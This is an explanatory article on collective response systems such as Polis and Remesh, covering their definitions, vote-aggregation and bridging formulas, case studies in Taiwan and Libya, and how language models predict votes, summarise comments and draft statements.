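# Collective response systems: Polis, Remesh and generative AI for group input

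## What a collective response system is

A collective response system puts an open question to a group of people, lets them answer in their own words and vote on one another's answers, and reports the answers that best represent the group. The two best-known examples are Polis, an open-source website that governments have used for public consultations, and Remesh, a commercial platform that the United Nations has used to hear from people in war zones. Both date from the early 2010s. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on technology and democracy, introduced the term "collective response system" in February 2023 and set out what such systems share.

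Collective response systems exist because conversation does not work well in large groups. Ten people round a table can all speak and hear each other, but if a thousand people speak for one minute each, the meeting lasts more than sixteen hours. According to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023), even with a few hundred participants, nobody has time to take in and judge everyone else's views, and no moderator can keep track of the points they raise. This is why a few people who claim to speak for the rest have usually done the deliberating.

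An opinion poll can survey any number of people, but pollsters choose the possible answers in advance. In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik and Levy (2012) describe an older experiment on what people value in a job. When the question offered five answers, virtually everyone picked one of them, but when respondents wrote their own, nearly 60% gave an answer that fitted none of the five.

### The definition

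In Ovadya's definition, a collective response system takes a group and a prompt as inputs. The prompt is an open question or unfinished sentence. Members write short responses to it (responding) and vote on each other's responses (evaluating). The system then uses the votes to work out where the group stands (distilling). The output is a representative distillation, which conveys which responses best represent the group.

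Ovadya gives the example of a city that asks five thousand residents to write what they think about its schools. Reading every answer would take each resident nearly fourteen hours at ten seconds per answer, so each votes on only a small share. The system combines these votes to estimate how the whole group regards each answer, then gives the city the answers that best represent its residents. Ovadya calls this "generative voting" because the residents write the answers they vote on, whereas officials would write them in a referendum or survey.

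A collective response system has three defining properties. Participants have agency, meaning they can say what they want in their own words. They communicate in parallel, so everyone can contribute at once. The process must also end in a representative distillation of what they said, rather than only a collection of comments.

Ovadya adds four design principles. Roughly, a system should put the group's answer ahead of the popularity of individual contributors (orientation to the collective), keep people on the question (to the prompt), encourage thought (to deliberation), and give every response a similar chance of being read and judged (to a fair hearing).

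He treats the properties as yes-or-no and the principles as open to interpretation. This makes sense because anyone can check whether a website lets people write their own answers, while giving those answers a fair hearing is a matter of degree and depends on what counts as fair. A fair hearing is hard to provide in Polis. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that participants had access to less than half of the statements, as Polis calls its responses. People can add statements for as long as a conversation runs, so someone who votes on the first day and leaves never sees later ones. A late statement can still collect many votes, but only from people who are still taking part. In its live sessions, Remesh first gathers the responses to a prompt and then, as Konya and colleagues describe, draws them for voting with equal probability.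 That is closer to a fair hearing, but everyone has to be online in the same few minutes.

### Hard cases

An ordinary opinion poll does not meet the requirement of participant agency. Adding an "other" box does not change this, because respondents don't vote on what others write there.

A Reddit thread is a more awkward case. Users write what they like and post in parallel, and their up-votes and down-votes produce a ranking that shows what the crowd supports. Ovadya accepts that it has the properties but says that it fails most of the principles. A comment that gets early votes rises in the ranking, so more people read it and vote for it, while a comment posted an hour later may get no readers. Konya and colleagues point out that people also vote for jokes, which encourages contributors to write them.

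James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, a format that political scientists regard highly, in the late 1980s. A random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, spends a weekend in moderated small groups and in sessions with experts, and then answers the questionnaire again. Participants talk freely all weekend, but the headline result is the shift in their answers to questions that the organisers wrote. On a strict reading, the deliberative poll is therefore not a collective response system, because it does not distil the participants' own responses.

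A citizens' assembly does produce its own text. About a hundred people, chosen by lottery to mirror the population, study an issue over five to thirty days and write recommendations. It lacks parallel communication, since members mostly take turns speaking. Splitting into small groups helps, but members then no longer hear what the other groups say. These limits don't make an assembly inferior, and no collective response system has produced a result as significant as that of the Irish assembly of 2016–17. In that assembly, 64% of members backed abortion without restriction up to twelve weeks, and in the 2018 referendum, 66.4% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban.

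Later authors have used the term more loosely. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) applies it to Community Notes, the feature of the social network X through which users write and rate corrections to misleading posts. But Community Notes users are not asked a question, as Gelauff observes, so the system lacks one of Ovadya's two inputs. In *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024), including Ovadya, prefer the name "collective dialogue systems" and place them between surveys and focus groups.

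### Wiki surveys and All Our Ideas

The closest predecessor of collective response systems is the wiki survey, which Salganik and Levy modelled on Wikipedia. They wanted surveys to be greedy (taking as much or as little as each person cares to give), collaborative (respondents add answers for later respondents to judge) and adaptive (earlier responses determine what is asked next). Their website, All Our Ideas, has visitors choose the better of two answers to a question. Visitors can judge as many pairs as they like or add their own answers.

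The site scores each idea from 0 to 100. The score estimates the chance that the idea would beat a randomly chosen rival in the eyes of a randomly chosen respondent. For live results the site uses a simple formula, in which *w* is the number of contests the idea has won and *l* the number it has lost:

score = 100 × (*w* + 1) / (*w* + *l* + 2)

A new idea therefore starts at 50, and one with 30 wins and 10 losses scores about 74. Under this formula, a person who votes a hundred times counts a hundred times as much as a person who votes once. To correct this, Salganik and Levy fitted a slower statistical model that estimates each respondent's view of each idea. In their two case studies, the two methods agreed closely, with a correlation of about 0.95.

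In one of those cases, the New York City mayor's office ran a survey for the city's sustainability plan. It seeded the survey with 25 ideas in October 2010, and over about four months 1,436 respondents cast 31,893 votes. After the office removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, the survey contained 269 ideas. Respondents' ideas scored lower on average than the seeds, but there were many more of them and their quality varied more, so they took most of the highest and lowest places, including eight of the top ten. The highest-scoring idea was to protect the city's drinking water by banning fracking in its watershed. Officials said they would have written "protect the watershed" without mentioning fracking. The respondents were volunteers, so the scores reflect their views and not those of New Yorkers in general.

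All Our Ideas is a collective response system because it has the three properties. Its weakness is that paired votes measure only relative support, so someone who likes every idea and someone who loathes every idea can produce identical data. Polis asks people to agree, disagree or pass on one statement at a time, which measures support directly but doesn't show which of two statements a person prefers when they agree with both. Remesh collects both kinds of vote.

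Collective response systems and wiki surveys overlap heavily, and Polis owes something to the wiki survey. But a collective response system need not be greedy, meaning that it need not take as much input as each person will give. Remesh allows each participant one response per prompt and has them vote for the rest of their time. Greedy systems do collect more information. In New York, a fixed quota of ten votes per respondent would have discarded about three-quarters of the votes. But most of that extra information comes from the keenest people, and a convener (whoever sets the prompt and recruits the group) may have good reason to limit their input.

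### From one prompt to a dialogue

A collective dialogue is a series of prompts, each yielding one distillation, in which later responses build on earlier results. On Remesh, a moderator puts a question to the whole group, reads the distillation a few minutes later, and decides what to ask next. Konya and colleagues report that a typical session lasts about an hour and includes about thirty such rounds, a handful of ordinary polls, and about thirty messages that participants only read. A Polis conversation usually keeps to one prompt for weeks or months, though participants can watch the results change and respond to them. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes online deliberation in general as this kind of loop of drawing out ideas, drawing out attitudes to them, and reporting back.

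Different people can take part at each link in the chain. For example, parents could say what is wrong with the schools, teachers could propose remedies for the top complaints, and taxpayers could judge those remedies.

Ovadya compares collective response systems to generative AI. A language model takes a prompt and returns new text, and developers chain such steps by feeding one output into the next prompt. A collective response system also takes a prompt and returns new text, but people write it. He therefore uses the term "generative CI", short for generative collective intelligence. The comparison is about how the process is structured, and none of the three steps needs a language model.

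### Taiwan and Libya

The case that made Polis famous began with Uber's arrival in Taiwan in 2013. Taxi drivers objected, and regulators disagreed about what to do. vTaiwan, a consultation process that civic-minded programmers ran with the government, put the question to the public on Polis. The consultation took place in 2015, although some accounts, including Gelauff's, place it in 2018, the year Hsiao, Lin and colleagues published their study of it, *vTaiwan*. Uber's analysis of the results dates the consultation to 17 July to 15 August, and the transcript of the public meeting that followed, on archive.tw (2015), is dated 27 August 2015.

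Estimates of turnout range from 3,000, in Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*, to more than 4,000, in g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* (2018). Far fewer people voted on any one statement. Those that Uber chose to cite had between 233 and 555 voters. Of the 233 people who voted on one statement, 95% agreed that the government should use Uber's challenge to improve taxi regulation, so that taxi drivers and passengers got service as good as Uber's. Among people who had used Uber, 83% felt safe in its cars even without professional licences or markings, compared with 45% of those who had not.

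The points of agreement set the agenda for the August meeting, where ministries, Uber and taxi firms responded to them in turn. The moderator said that some of the six joint recommendations contradicted each other. The transport ministry's official argued that Uber was a taxi business, not a form of ride-sharing, and that the market already had too many taxis. Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences, and in May 2016, Shareable reports, the government pledged to ratify the consensus points. Taxis no longer had to be yellow, and app-based services became legal if they did not undercut existing fares.

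The quarrel continued, and in December 2016 the legislature sharply raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger transport, in an amendment aimed at Uber, according to Fortune's *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016). Uber eventually registered as a taxi fleet, according to Audrey Tang, who helped run the consultation and later became Taiwan's digital minister. The terms look much like those of 2016. It is hard to say how much of this outcome to credit to Polis and how much to the fines.

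Remesh's best-known use was in Libya, where the UN mission was trying to end years of civil war. Its envoy, Stephanie Williams, held text dialogues with members of the public from both sides while military delegations negotiated. Konya and colleagues note that the delegations reached a ceasefire a week after the first dialogue. Konya works for Remesh, and the timing is weak evidence that the dialogue helped, since the talks were already under way. The use of a later dialogue is better documented. On 17 January 2021 Williams held a session with 1,000 Libyans, most of them inside the country. UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021) reports that 76% favoured national elections that December and 69% wanted a unified interim executive until then. Williams promised to use the answers in all the UN-run negotiations. In both countries, the results went to people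 who were already negotiating and were not bound to follow them.

### Gut opinions

Ovadya's own main reservation is about depth. A single round collects people's first answers, which may differ from what they would think after hearing the evidence and the other side. Deliberative polls and assemblies are designed to collect those more considered views and take days to do it, whereas a Polis participant may spend a few minutes.

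He replies that repeating the process and combining it with other methods partly fix this. In a collective dialogue, people see other views, and sometimes expert material, before they answer again. A convener can also pair a collective response system with an assembly, so that a small group can think carefully about the wide range of views gathered from a large one. Austria did this in 2022, when its national climate assembly met over six weekends while five Polis conversations, with more than 5,000 participants in all, informed its work.

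"Partly" is accurate because thirty rounds in an hour leave about two minutes for each, and the pairing gives time for reflection only to the hundred people in the assembly, not to the thousands who voted online.

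## How Polis and Remesh turn votes into group answers

Polis and Remesh both start from a vote matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each response. Most of its cells are empty because nobody votes on everything. In the example below, +1 means agree, −1 means disagree, 0 means pass, and a question mark means the participant never saw the response.

| | Start the school day later | Free lunches for all | Ban phones |
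|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | ? | −1 |
| Ben | +1 | +1 | ? |
| Chloe | ? | 0 | −1 |
| Dev | −1 | +1 | +1 |

A convener wants to know how the whole group regards each response, and whether the support comes from one camp or from several.

### How Polis sorts people into groups

According to *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the software first fills each empty cell with the average of the agree, disagree and pass votes in that column. The three votes on free lunches average 0.67, so Ana's empty cell gets 0.67. Polis generally leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes, whose row would be almost entirely averages.

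Each row is now a list of numbers that serve as a participant's coordinates. Three statements would place each participant at a point in three-dimensional space, but a hundred statements require a hundred dimensions, which can't be drawn. Polis therefore uses principal component analysis to reduce the coordinates to a two-dimensional map. This technique finds the direction along which participants differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining difference. Polis plots everyone on those two axes, and people who vote alike usually end up close together.

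People who have voted on only a few statements appear near the centre whatever they think, because their rows are mostly averages. To offset this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(*C*/*Cp*), where *C* is the number of statements and *Cp* is the number that the person voted on. Someone who has voted on a quarter of the statements is therefore moved twice as far from the centre.

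Polis then uses k-means clustering to divide the people on the map into groups. It places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average position of its people. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated groups. A new number has to give the best result four times in a row before Polis adopts it, so that the number of groups doesn't keep changing as votes come in.

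Finally, Polis estimates the support for each statement within each group:

support = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards 50% when there are few votes. Polis then multiplies all the groups' support rates to get the statement's group-informed consensus. It also lists the statements that set each group apart, which it chooses partly by comparing how likely people inside and outside the group are to vote a certain way.

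### How Remesh does it

On Remesh, people vote on randomly drawn responses, either by judging one at a time or by choosing between two. Software then predicts the votes people did not cast, and Remesh calculates support from the cast and predicted votes together.

Remesh usually takes its groups from demographics instead of from the votes. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, grouped Americans by characteristics such as age, gender, religion, race and political party. They scored each response by its support in the group that liked it least, which they call max-min bridging agreement. If *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the support rates in the *n* groups, the score *b* is:

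*b* = min(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ)

Demographic groups are easy to explain and stay the same as votes come in, but they may not differ in opinion. One of the team's prompts asked 273 people how an AI assistant should handle vaccine questions that lack a medical consensus. One response wanted the assistant to describe the debate and the arguments, while another wanted it to avoid the topic and leave it to professionals. Both had an estimated 55% support overall and at least 51% in each of seven groups defined by age, religion and gender, so two contradictory answers looked equally like common ground. Polis is more likely to detect such a split because it builds its groups from the votes.

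Remesh also reports a "plural subset", a small set of responses chosen so that every participant prefers at least one of them to nearly all other responses. To find it, the software estimates how each person would rank every response. In a live session, participants see this subset after each prompt, along with the share of the group that agreed with their own response.

### Three rules, three winners

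Both scores are forms of bridging, which ranks responses by their support across differing groups instead of by total support. The choice of rule can change which response wins. Suppose group A has 60 people, group B has 40, and everyone votes on three responses.

| Response | Support in A | Support in B | Total support | Product | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 30% | **72%** | 0.30 | 30% |
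| Y | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | **60%** |
| Z | 80% | 55% | 70% | **0.44** | 55% |

Total support picks X, the product picks Z, and max-min picks Y. (The table leaves out Polis's added 1 and 2, which would not change the order here.)

Total support counts everyone equally, so a united majority can win with little support from anyone else. X wins even though 28 of the 40 people in group B do not support it.

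The product is the share of pairs, one person from each group, in which both people support the response. Pairing each member of A with each member of B gives 2,400 pairs, and both people support Z in 1,056 of them, or 44%. A high product therefore means that many people could find someone in the other group who agrees with them. Strong support in one group can partly make up for weaker support in the other, but a group that is united against a response can make the product very low. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, presents this as a protection against the tyranny of the majority.

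Under max-min, only the least supportive group counts. Choosing Y over Z gains two supporters in group B and loses twelve in group A. That is a bad trade if the aim is to please as many people as possible, but it may be worthwhile in a peace negotiation, where either side can walk out.

The two bridging rules also define an even split differently. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of groups of 70 and 30 people and a response with 60 supporters in total. Max-min is highest when 60% of each group supports the response. The product is highest when each group supplies 30 supporters, which is everyone in the small group but only 43% of the large one.

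Konya and colleagues acknowledge that max-min ignores the size of groups and lets the least agreeable one decide. They propose a more flexible score, a weighted average of the groups' support rates in which group *j* gets the weight:

weight = e^(α(*b* − *a*ⱼ)) × *s*ⱼ^β

Here *s*ⱼ is group *j*'s share of the population and *b* is the max-min score. With α at 0 and β at 1, the formula gives total support. Raising α shifts weight to the least supportive group until the result is max-min. In the example, with β at 1, X wins until α reaches about 0.2, Z wins from there to about 7, and Y wins above that. The votes don't determine the right α, so the convener has to decide how much weight to give the least supportive group.

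### What bridging can miss

Suppose ten people in group B use wheelchairs and want lifts in every school. They persuade six people in group A, but nobody else votes for the idea because lifts don't affect them. The idea gets 16% total support, a product of 0.025 and a max-min score of 10%, so it loses under all three rules. So although bridging lets group B block what it dislikes, it doesn't help a few of its members get what they need.

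The plural subset is a good way to address this. If the wheelchair users prefer lifts to nearly everything else, the software has to include that response, or one much like it, because a subset without it would not represent them. This works only if the software predicts their rankings correctly, which is probably hardest for people with unusual views. The subset also helps only if the convener uses it. Konya and colleagues drafted their policies from the responses with the highest max-min scores, so a concern could appear in the subset but not in the draft.

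Max-min can also reward responses that hardly anyone supports. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, imagine 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats, with each party agreeing internally. If one Republican and one Democrat share a view that nobody else holds, that view scores 1%, while a response that every Republican and no Democrat supports scores zero. Polis avoids this problem here because the 1 and 2 in its formula give the Republicans' response the higher product. A convener using max-min can avoid it by requiring a minimum level of total support.

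A response can also score well for bad reasons. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) note that people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority. They define the goal of bridging as more understanding and trust across divides, and treat approval from different groups as a promising sign of it. A high score on Polis or Remesh shows that the groups agree on something, but that agreement may not make them trust each other more.

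Blair and colleagues object to dividing people into groups only one way. People who split one way over taxes may split another way over religion, so a response that bridges the first divide may not bridge the second. Their alternative uses every response as a dividing line. To score a response proposing free lunches, for example, they would measure its support among people who want to ban phones and among those who don't, then do the same for every other response and average the results. In tests on French presidential election data and Polis votes, their scores were much more robust to missing votes than Polis's. The convener also doesn't have to choose the groups, though the result still depends on which responses people write.

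### Which statements people see

Polis doesn't show statements with equal probability. Gelauff worked out its routing formula from the source code. The chance that a statement comes up next is proportional to its priority:

priority = [(1 − *p*) × (*E* + 1) × *a* × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

*S* is the number of votes on the statement so far. The agreement rate *a* is (agree votes + 1) / (*S* + 2), and the pass rate *p* is (passes + 1) / (*S* + 2). *E* measures how far the statement lies from the centre of the opinion map, so it is high for statements that separate the groups. The last term gives new statements a bonus that starts at 9 and falls to 3 after ten votes.

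If two statements have ten votes each and the same *E*, but everyone agreed with the first and disagreed with the second, their *a* values are 11/12 and 1/12. The other terms are equal, so after squaring, the first statement's weight is 11², or 121, times the second's. With thirty votes each, it would be 961 times. Early passes lower a statement's weight even more than early disagreements do, because they raise *p* as well as lowering *a*. If the first five voters all pass, the statement's weight falls to roughly one five-hundredth of a new statement's.

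Small and colleagues argue that this kind of weighting makes the best use of participants' time. Once ten people have rejected a statement, an eleventh vote probably adds little, whereas a vote on a popular or divisive statement may help find a consensus or place someone on the opinion map. But the first ten voters may all have come from the same mailing list. On a plain reading, such unequal odds of being shown do not meet Ovadya's fair-hearing principle. The bonus for new statements helps, but it fades before most participants arrive.

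Polis came closer to the principle for long periods. Until January 2018, including during the Uber consultation in Taiwan, it gave all statements equal priority. A bug had the same effect from March 2025 to July 2026, and Gelauff suggests using it as a natural experiment. In his data, about 82% of the statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. Weighted routing may contribute to this, since people who mostly see agreeable statements may write more of them. If so, statements from the bug period should be less agreeable.

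Conveners also limit what people see. In the 112 conversations that Gelauff could classify by type, conveners rejected about 45% of submitted statements. A few large conversations account for many of these rejections, and the typical rate was lower. Polis doesn't show participants whether their statements were accepted.

### How far to trust the groups

Accounts of Polis conversations often lead with the number of opinion groups. To find out what produces these numbers, Gelauff searched the web for published data and collected 271 conversations with 8.6 million votes in total. He excluded those with fewer than 100 voters, suspect votes or no clear voting period, which left 119 conversations with a median of 332 participants and 128 statements. These are not a random sample, since they include only conversations whose data conveners published, and one Slovak organisation ran 22 of them.

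Of the 114 conversations with a recorded number of groups, 74.6% had exactly two. Polis never tests for a single group, so it splits people into two halves even when their opinions form one big cloud. The percentage is therefore not evidence that most publics are split into two camps.

The number of groups also depends on the order of events, because Polis recalculates the groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated them from the final votes alone, he got the same number of groups in 70 of 112 conversations, more in 33 and fewer in 9. He does not say that his numbers are better. As The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* notes, there is no one "right way" to detect opinion groups.

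This matters because group-informed consensus depends on the groups. In the worked example, suppose Polis splits group A into one group of 40, who all support Z, and another of 20, of whom eight do. Z's product falls from 0.44 to 0.22, although nobody has changed a vote. X still scores 0.30, because everyone in both new groups supports it, so it now beats Z. A convener who wants to rely on a close ranking should therefore check it under several groupings.

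Missing votes are another source of doubt. Gelauff found that in conversations with few statements, the median participant voted on 93% of those available during their first visit, compared with 15% in open-ended conversations, where the list kept growing. People spent about four minutes in both cases and cast similar numbers of votes, 33 and 27. Allowing more statements mostly spreads the same effort across a longer list, so Polis has to fill in most of a typical participant's row with averages.

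In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, the computer scientist Davide Grossi calls this averaging crude and questions whether it is democratic to assign people views they never expressed. The second objection seems stronger against Remesh, whose published percentages include predicted votes. In Polis, the averages affect which group a person is placed in, but the support rates are based only on recorded votes.

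Some recorded votes were never cast, because Polis assumes that authors agree with their own statements and enters an agree vote for them. Gelauff used authors' earlier votes to predict how they would have voted on the 6,980 statements where this was possible, and predicted that the author would disagree with 18.5% of them. Some of those predictions must be wrong, but people do sometimes submit a view they don't hold to see what others think of it. A false agree vote has little effect on a typical statement, which gets 79 votes, but it has more effect on a statement with five.

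Grossi also has doubts about the map and the groups. Principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data, and Polis votes are only slightly richer than that. The method keeps the total error small when it flattens the space, but this does not ensure that the map is fair to everyone. A small minority whose views differ along a third dimension may not stand out on the map. Similarly, k-means keeps the total distance between people and their group's centre small, but a few people can still end up in a group whose centre is far from their own views. Researchers have developed fairer clustering methods, but Grossi does not test whether they would change the results of real Polis conversations.

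A system can also choose a set of statements without first grouping participants. Grossi describes a rule that picks a fixed number of statements so that as many participants as possible approve of at least one. Remesh's plural subset is similar. Other rules give each like-minded block of participants a share of the list proportional to its size.

There is some experimental evidence for choosing statements this way. *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024) reports a randomised trial, with a nationally representative sample, that compared Polis's summary with two alternatives. One used social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, to cover as many perspectives as possible. The other used argumentation theory to keep the comments within each perspective from contradicting one another. Participants consistently felt that the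 social choice summary represented their concerns better than Polis's did. Asking participants this is a sensible way to test a summary that claims to represent them, though officials might still find a map of opinion groups more useful. Venkat cautions that the social choice method needs more theoretical work before it fully suits real consultations.

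## What language models do in these systems

Polis's developers originally built it on votes alone, without a language model, because they judged the language software of 2012 too crude for short comments, according to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023). Remesh uses a language model to predict votes. Researchers have since given models larger tasks, and models now summarise what participants wrote, write new statements for them and, in some experiments, argue on their behalf.

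### Predicting missing votes

Researchers call the prediction of missing votes "elicitation inference" and argue for it on grounds of fairness as well as practicality. Goldberg and colleagues point out that when people can vote as often as they like, some groups cast far more votes than others, which biases the totals. Predicting the missing votes gives everyone a complete row in the vote matrix.

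*Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* (Konya, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) introduces STUMP, the best-documented method, which combines a language model with a latent factor model. A latent factor model gives every participant and every response a short list of numbers, then adjusts the numbers until they reproduce the votes people cast. Shops and streaming services recommend products in a similar way. On its own, a latent factor model can't place a response that nobody has voted on yet.

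A language model helps because it can turn a text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. If Ana supports "start the school day later", the software can guess her view of "let teenagers sleep in" before anyone has voted on it. In a simplified form, the prediction is:

chance that person *i* agrees with response *j* = σ(*u*ᵢ · *W* *e*ⱼ)

Here *e*ⱼ is the language model's list for the response, and *W* is a table of weights that converts it into a list as long as the participant's, *u*ᵢ. The software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The function σ then turns the total into a probability, so a total of 0 gives 50% and 1.1 gives 75%. The software learns *u* and *W* from the votes.

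Konya and colleagues measure the savings as data efficiency, *NK*/*n*, where *N* is the number of people, *K* the number of responses and *n* the number of votes collected. If 1,000 people each write one response and vote on ten, the full matrix has a million cells and the group casts 10,000 votes, so the data efficiency is 100. With 10,000 people, the matrix has 100 million cells and the group casts 100,000 votes, so the efficiency rises to 1,000.

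Ten votes is only an illustration, but Konya and colleagues found that the number of votes needed per person stayed constant as the group and the list of responses grew. That makes very large dialogues feasible, but it also means that software supplies 99% of the first matrix and 99.9% of the second.

Revel and Pénigaud give STUMP's reported accuracy as 75% to 80%. This is hard to interpret without knowing how one-sided the votes were, since a program that always guesses "agree" is right 75% of the time if people agree with 75% of what they read. High accuracy can also hide a failure to predict a minority's votes. If ten people in a hundred want lifts in every school and the other ninety don't, a program that predicts ninety-nine or a hundred "disagree" votes is about 90% accurate but wrong about at least nine of the ten who want lifts.

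*Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) tested whether methods that predict missing votes preserve the overall pattern of opinion. The researchers took 14 consultations from Polis, Remesh and a similar platform, Make.org, hid some of the votes, and had several methods predict them. STUMP, run without one of its components, offered the best balance between accuracy and distortion, but no method preserved the overall pattern. For each response, the researchers used the recorded votes to calculate a range that probably contained its true support. No method kept at least 95% of the responses within their ranges in any consultation.

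Filling in missing votes also distorted the opinion groups. The researchers grouped participants by their recorded votes, then grouped them again with the missing votes filled in. On a scale where 100 means identical groupings and 0 means no more overlap than chance, the best method scored 22.9. More accurate methods did not reliably cause less distortion.

For a typical response, even the best method's prediction of support in the worst-affected demographic group was off by 21.7 percentage points. That figure may be too high because the estimates of each group's real support were rough. Two of the three consultations behind the figure had only about six votes per response, and the test used only the 15% of votes set aside for it.

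The 2022 work on STUMP found no gain in accuracy beyond five votes per person. Lequeu and colleagues found that more votes did help when they weighted "agree" and "disagree" votes equally in the accuracy score. More votes also reduced the errors in group support, but did little to preserve opinion groups. In 2024, Goldberg and colleagues were still calling for a way to calculate a margin of error for results that include predicted votes. Until conveners have one, they should publish the recorded votes alongside the predicted percentages.

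### Sorting, moderating and summarising

A good report on a Polis conversation takes dozens of hours of human analysis. To see whether a model could help, Small and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude the comments from a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in which about 2,000 of the town's 65,000 residents took part. Claude sorted them into topics such as housing and public health, under five broader headings, and the result matched what the team expected from their own analysis. A person can easily correct mistakes at this stage by moving a comment to another heading.

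Using a model for moderation is riskier. Polis moderators remove abusive, irrelevant and duplicate statements. A model could do this much faster, but each mistaken rejection silences a participant before anyone has voted on their statement. Participants might also hide instructions to the model in their comments, which is known as prompt injection. Small and colleagues therefore want people to keep checking the model's work.

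Researchers have tested language models most thoroughly on summarising. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and judged a summary, partly on how well it represented them. The study trained a small scoring model on these judgements and used it to compare 18 language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best averaged 0.62 and the worst 0.55. Scores rose with the number of opinions summarised, up to about 100, then levelled off.

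The researchers then asked 1,000 people about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI had changed their lives. Both groups were also asked whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them. Summaries represented people who said yes less well than the others, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When software instead identified the minority by how unusual their opinions were, the gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap, so the size of the minority doesn't explain the difference.

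A gap of 0.08 is large here, since it exceeds the difference between the best and worst models' overall scores. The measurement is imperfect, because the scoring model's ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.48, although general-purpose models did far worse as judges. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Some gap is reasonable, since a short summary has to leave something out. It is harder to decide how many people must share a view before a summary should include it.

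A summary can also mention a proposal but leave out the reasons people gave for it. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) describes a way to check for this by mapping the arguments for and against each proposal in a debate and comparing them with those in the summary. It also describes a summary's faithfulness to the debate as hard to assess.

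Beth Noveck, who studies how governments consult the public, argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026) that every summary determines what officials will never see. She wants summaries to preserve disagreement, let readers trace claims back to what people said, and give those people a way to contest the claims. Collective response systems are well suited to tracing claims. For example, a reader who sees in a summary of a Polis conversation that most residents want safer crossings can look up the statement and count the votes.

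### Writing new statements

Polis and Remesh traditionally choose from what participants wrote. But the statement that best represents a group may be one nobody submitted. The generative social choice framework, which combines language models with the mathematics of voting, therefore treats every possible statement as a candidate. It produces a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict each other.

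Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, give the language model two narrow tasks, called queries. A discriminative query asks how much a given person would like a given statement. A generative query asks for a statement, within a word limit, that as many people as possible in a given set would like to at least a certain level. An ordinary algorithm decides which queries to make and how to use the answers.

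The slate has a total word limit, which the algorithm in effect divides equally among the participants. In one test there were 41 people and 164 words, or four words each, so a 20-word statement needed five supporters to "pay" for it. The algorithm works like this:

1. It starts with everyone and the highest level of satisfaction, and gets the model to write candidate statements of different lengths.
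2. It has the model predict how much each person would like each candidate.
3. If the candidate with the most supporters has enough of them to pay for it, the algorithm adds it to the slate and removes the people who paid.
4. If no candidate has enough support, it lowers the level of satisfaction and tries again with whoever is left.

If the model answers every query correctly, the algorithm guarantees something to every group whose share of the slate's words is large enough to fit a statement that all its members would like to a certain level. At least one member will be matched to a statement they like that much. Space is also divided in proportion to support, so if nine people in ten hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, the first view gets nine-tenths of the words. Giving the two views equal space would include everyone's opinion but mislead the reader about how many people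 hold each.

Boehmer and colleagues work out how much the mistakes of real models weaken the guarantee. Let β be the largest error in predicting how much someone likes a statement. Let γ be the share of the best possible support that the model's statement achieves, and δ the amount by which that statement may fall short of the requested level of satisfaction. Let μ account for the model's tendency to write less than the word limit permits. The guarantee then covers only groups that are 1/(γμ) times as large as before, and only if their members fall short by more than 2β + δ.

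For example, suppose people rate statements from 1 to 6, β and δ are both 1, γ is 0.8 and μ is 1. A group that needed five members now needs seven, and the guarantee rules out only shortfalls of more than three points, which is over half the scale. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm could improve on 2β + δ. In their simulations, the process did much better than this worst case. But nobody knows how large these errors are for a real model and a real public, so a convener can't tell how much of the guarantee remains.

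They also built a working version, PROSE, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, and tried it on three sets of drug reviews and some comments from the Bowling Green conversation. They compared it with simpler methods, including asking GPT-4o directly for a proportional slate. The table gives average satisfaction with the slate on the six-point scale.

| Data | PROSE | GPT-4o, given the opinions | GPT-4o, given only the topic |
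|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, ratings evenly spread | 3.42 | 2.76 | 2.58 |
| Birth control, extreme and middling ratings | 3.87 | 3.10 | 2.77 |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 2.75 | 3.15 |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 3.06 | 2.54 |

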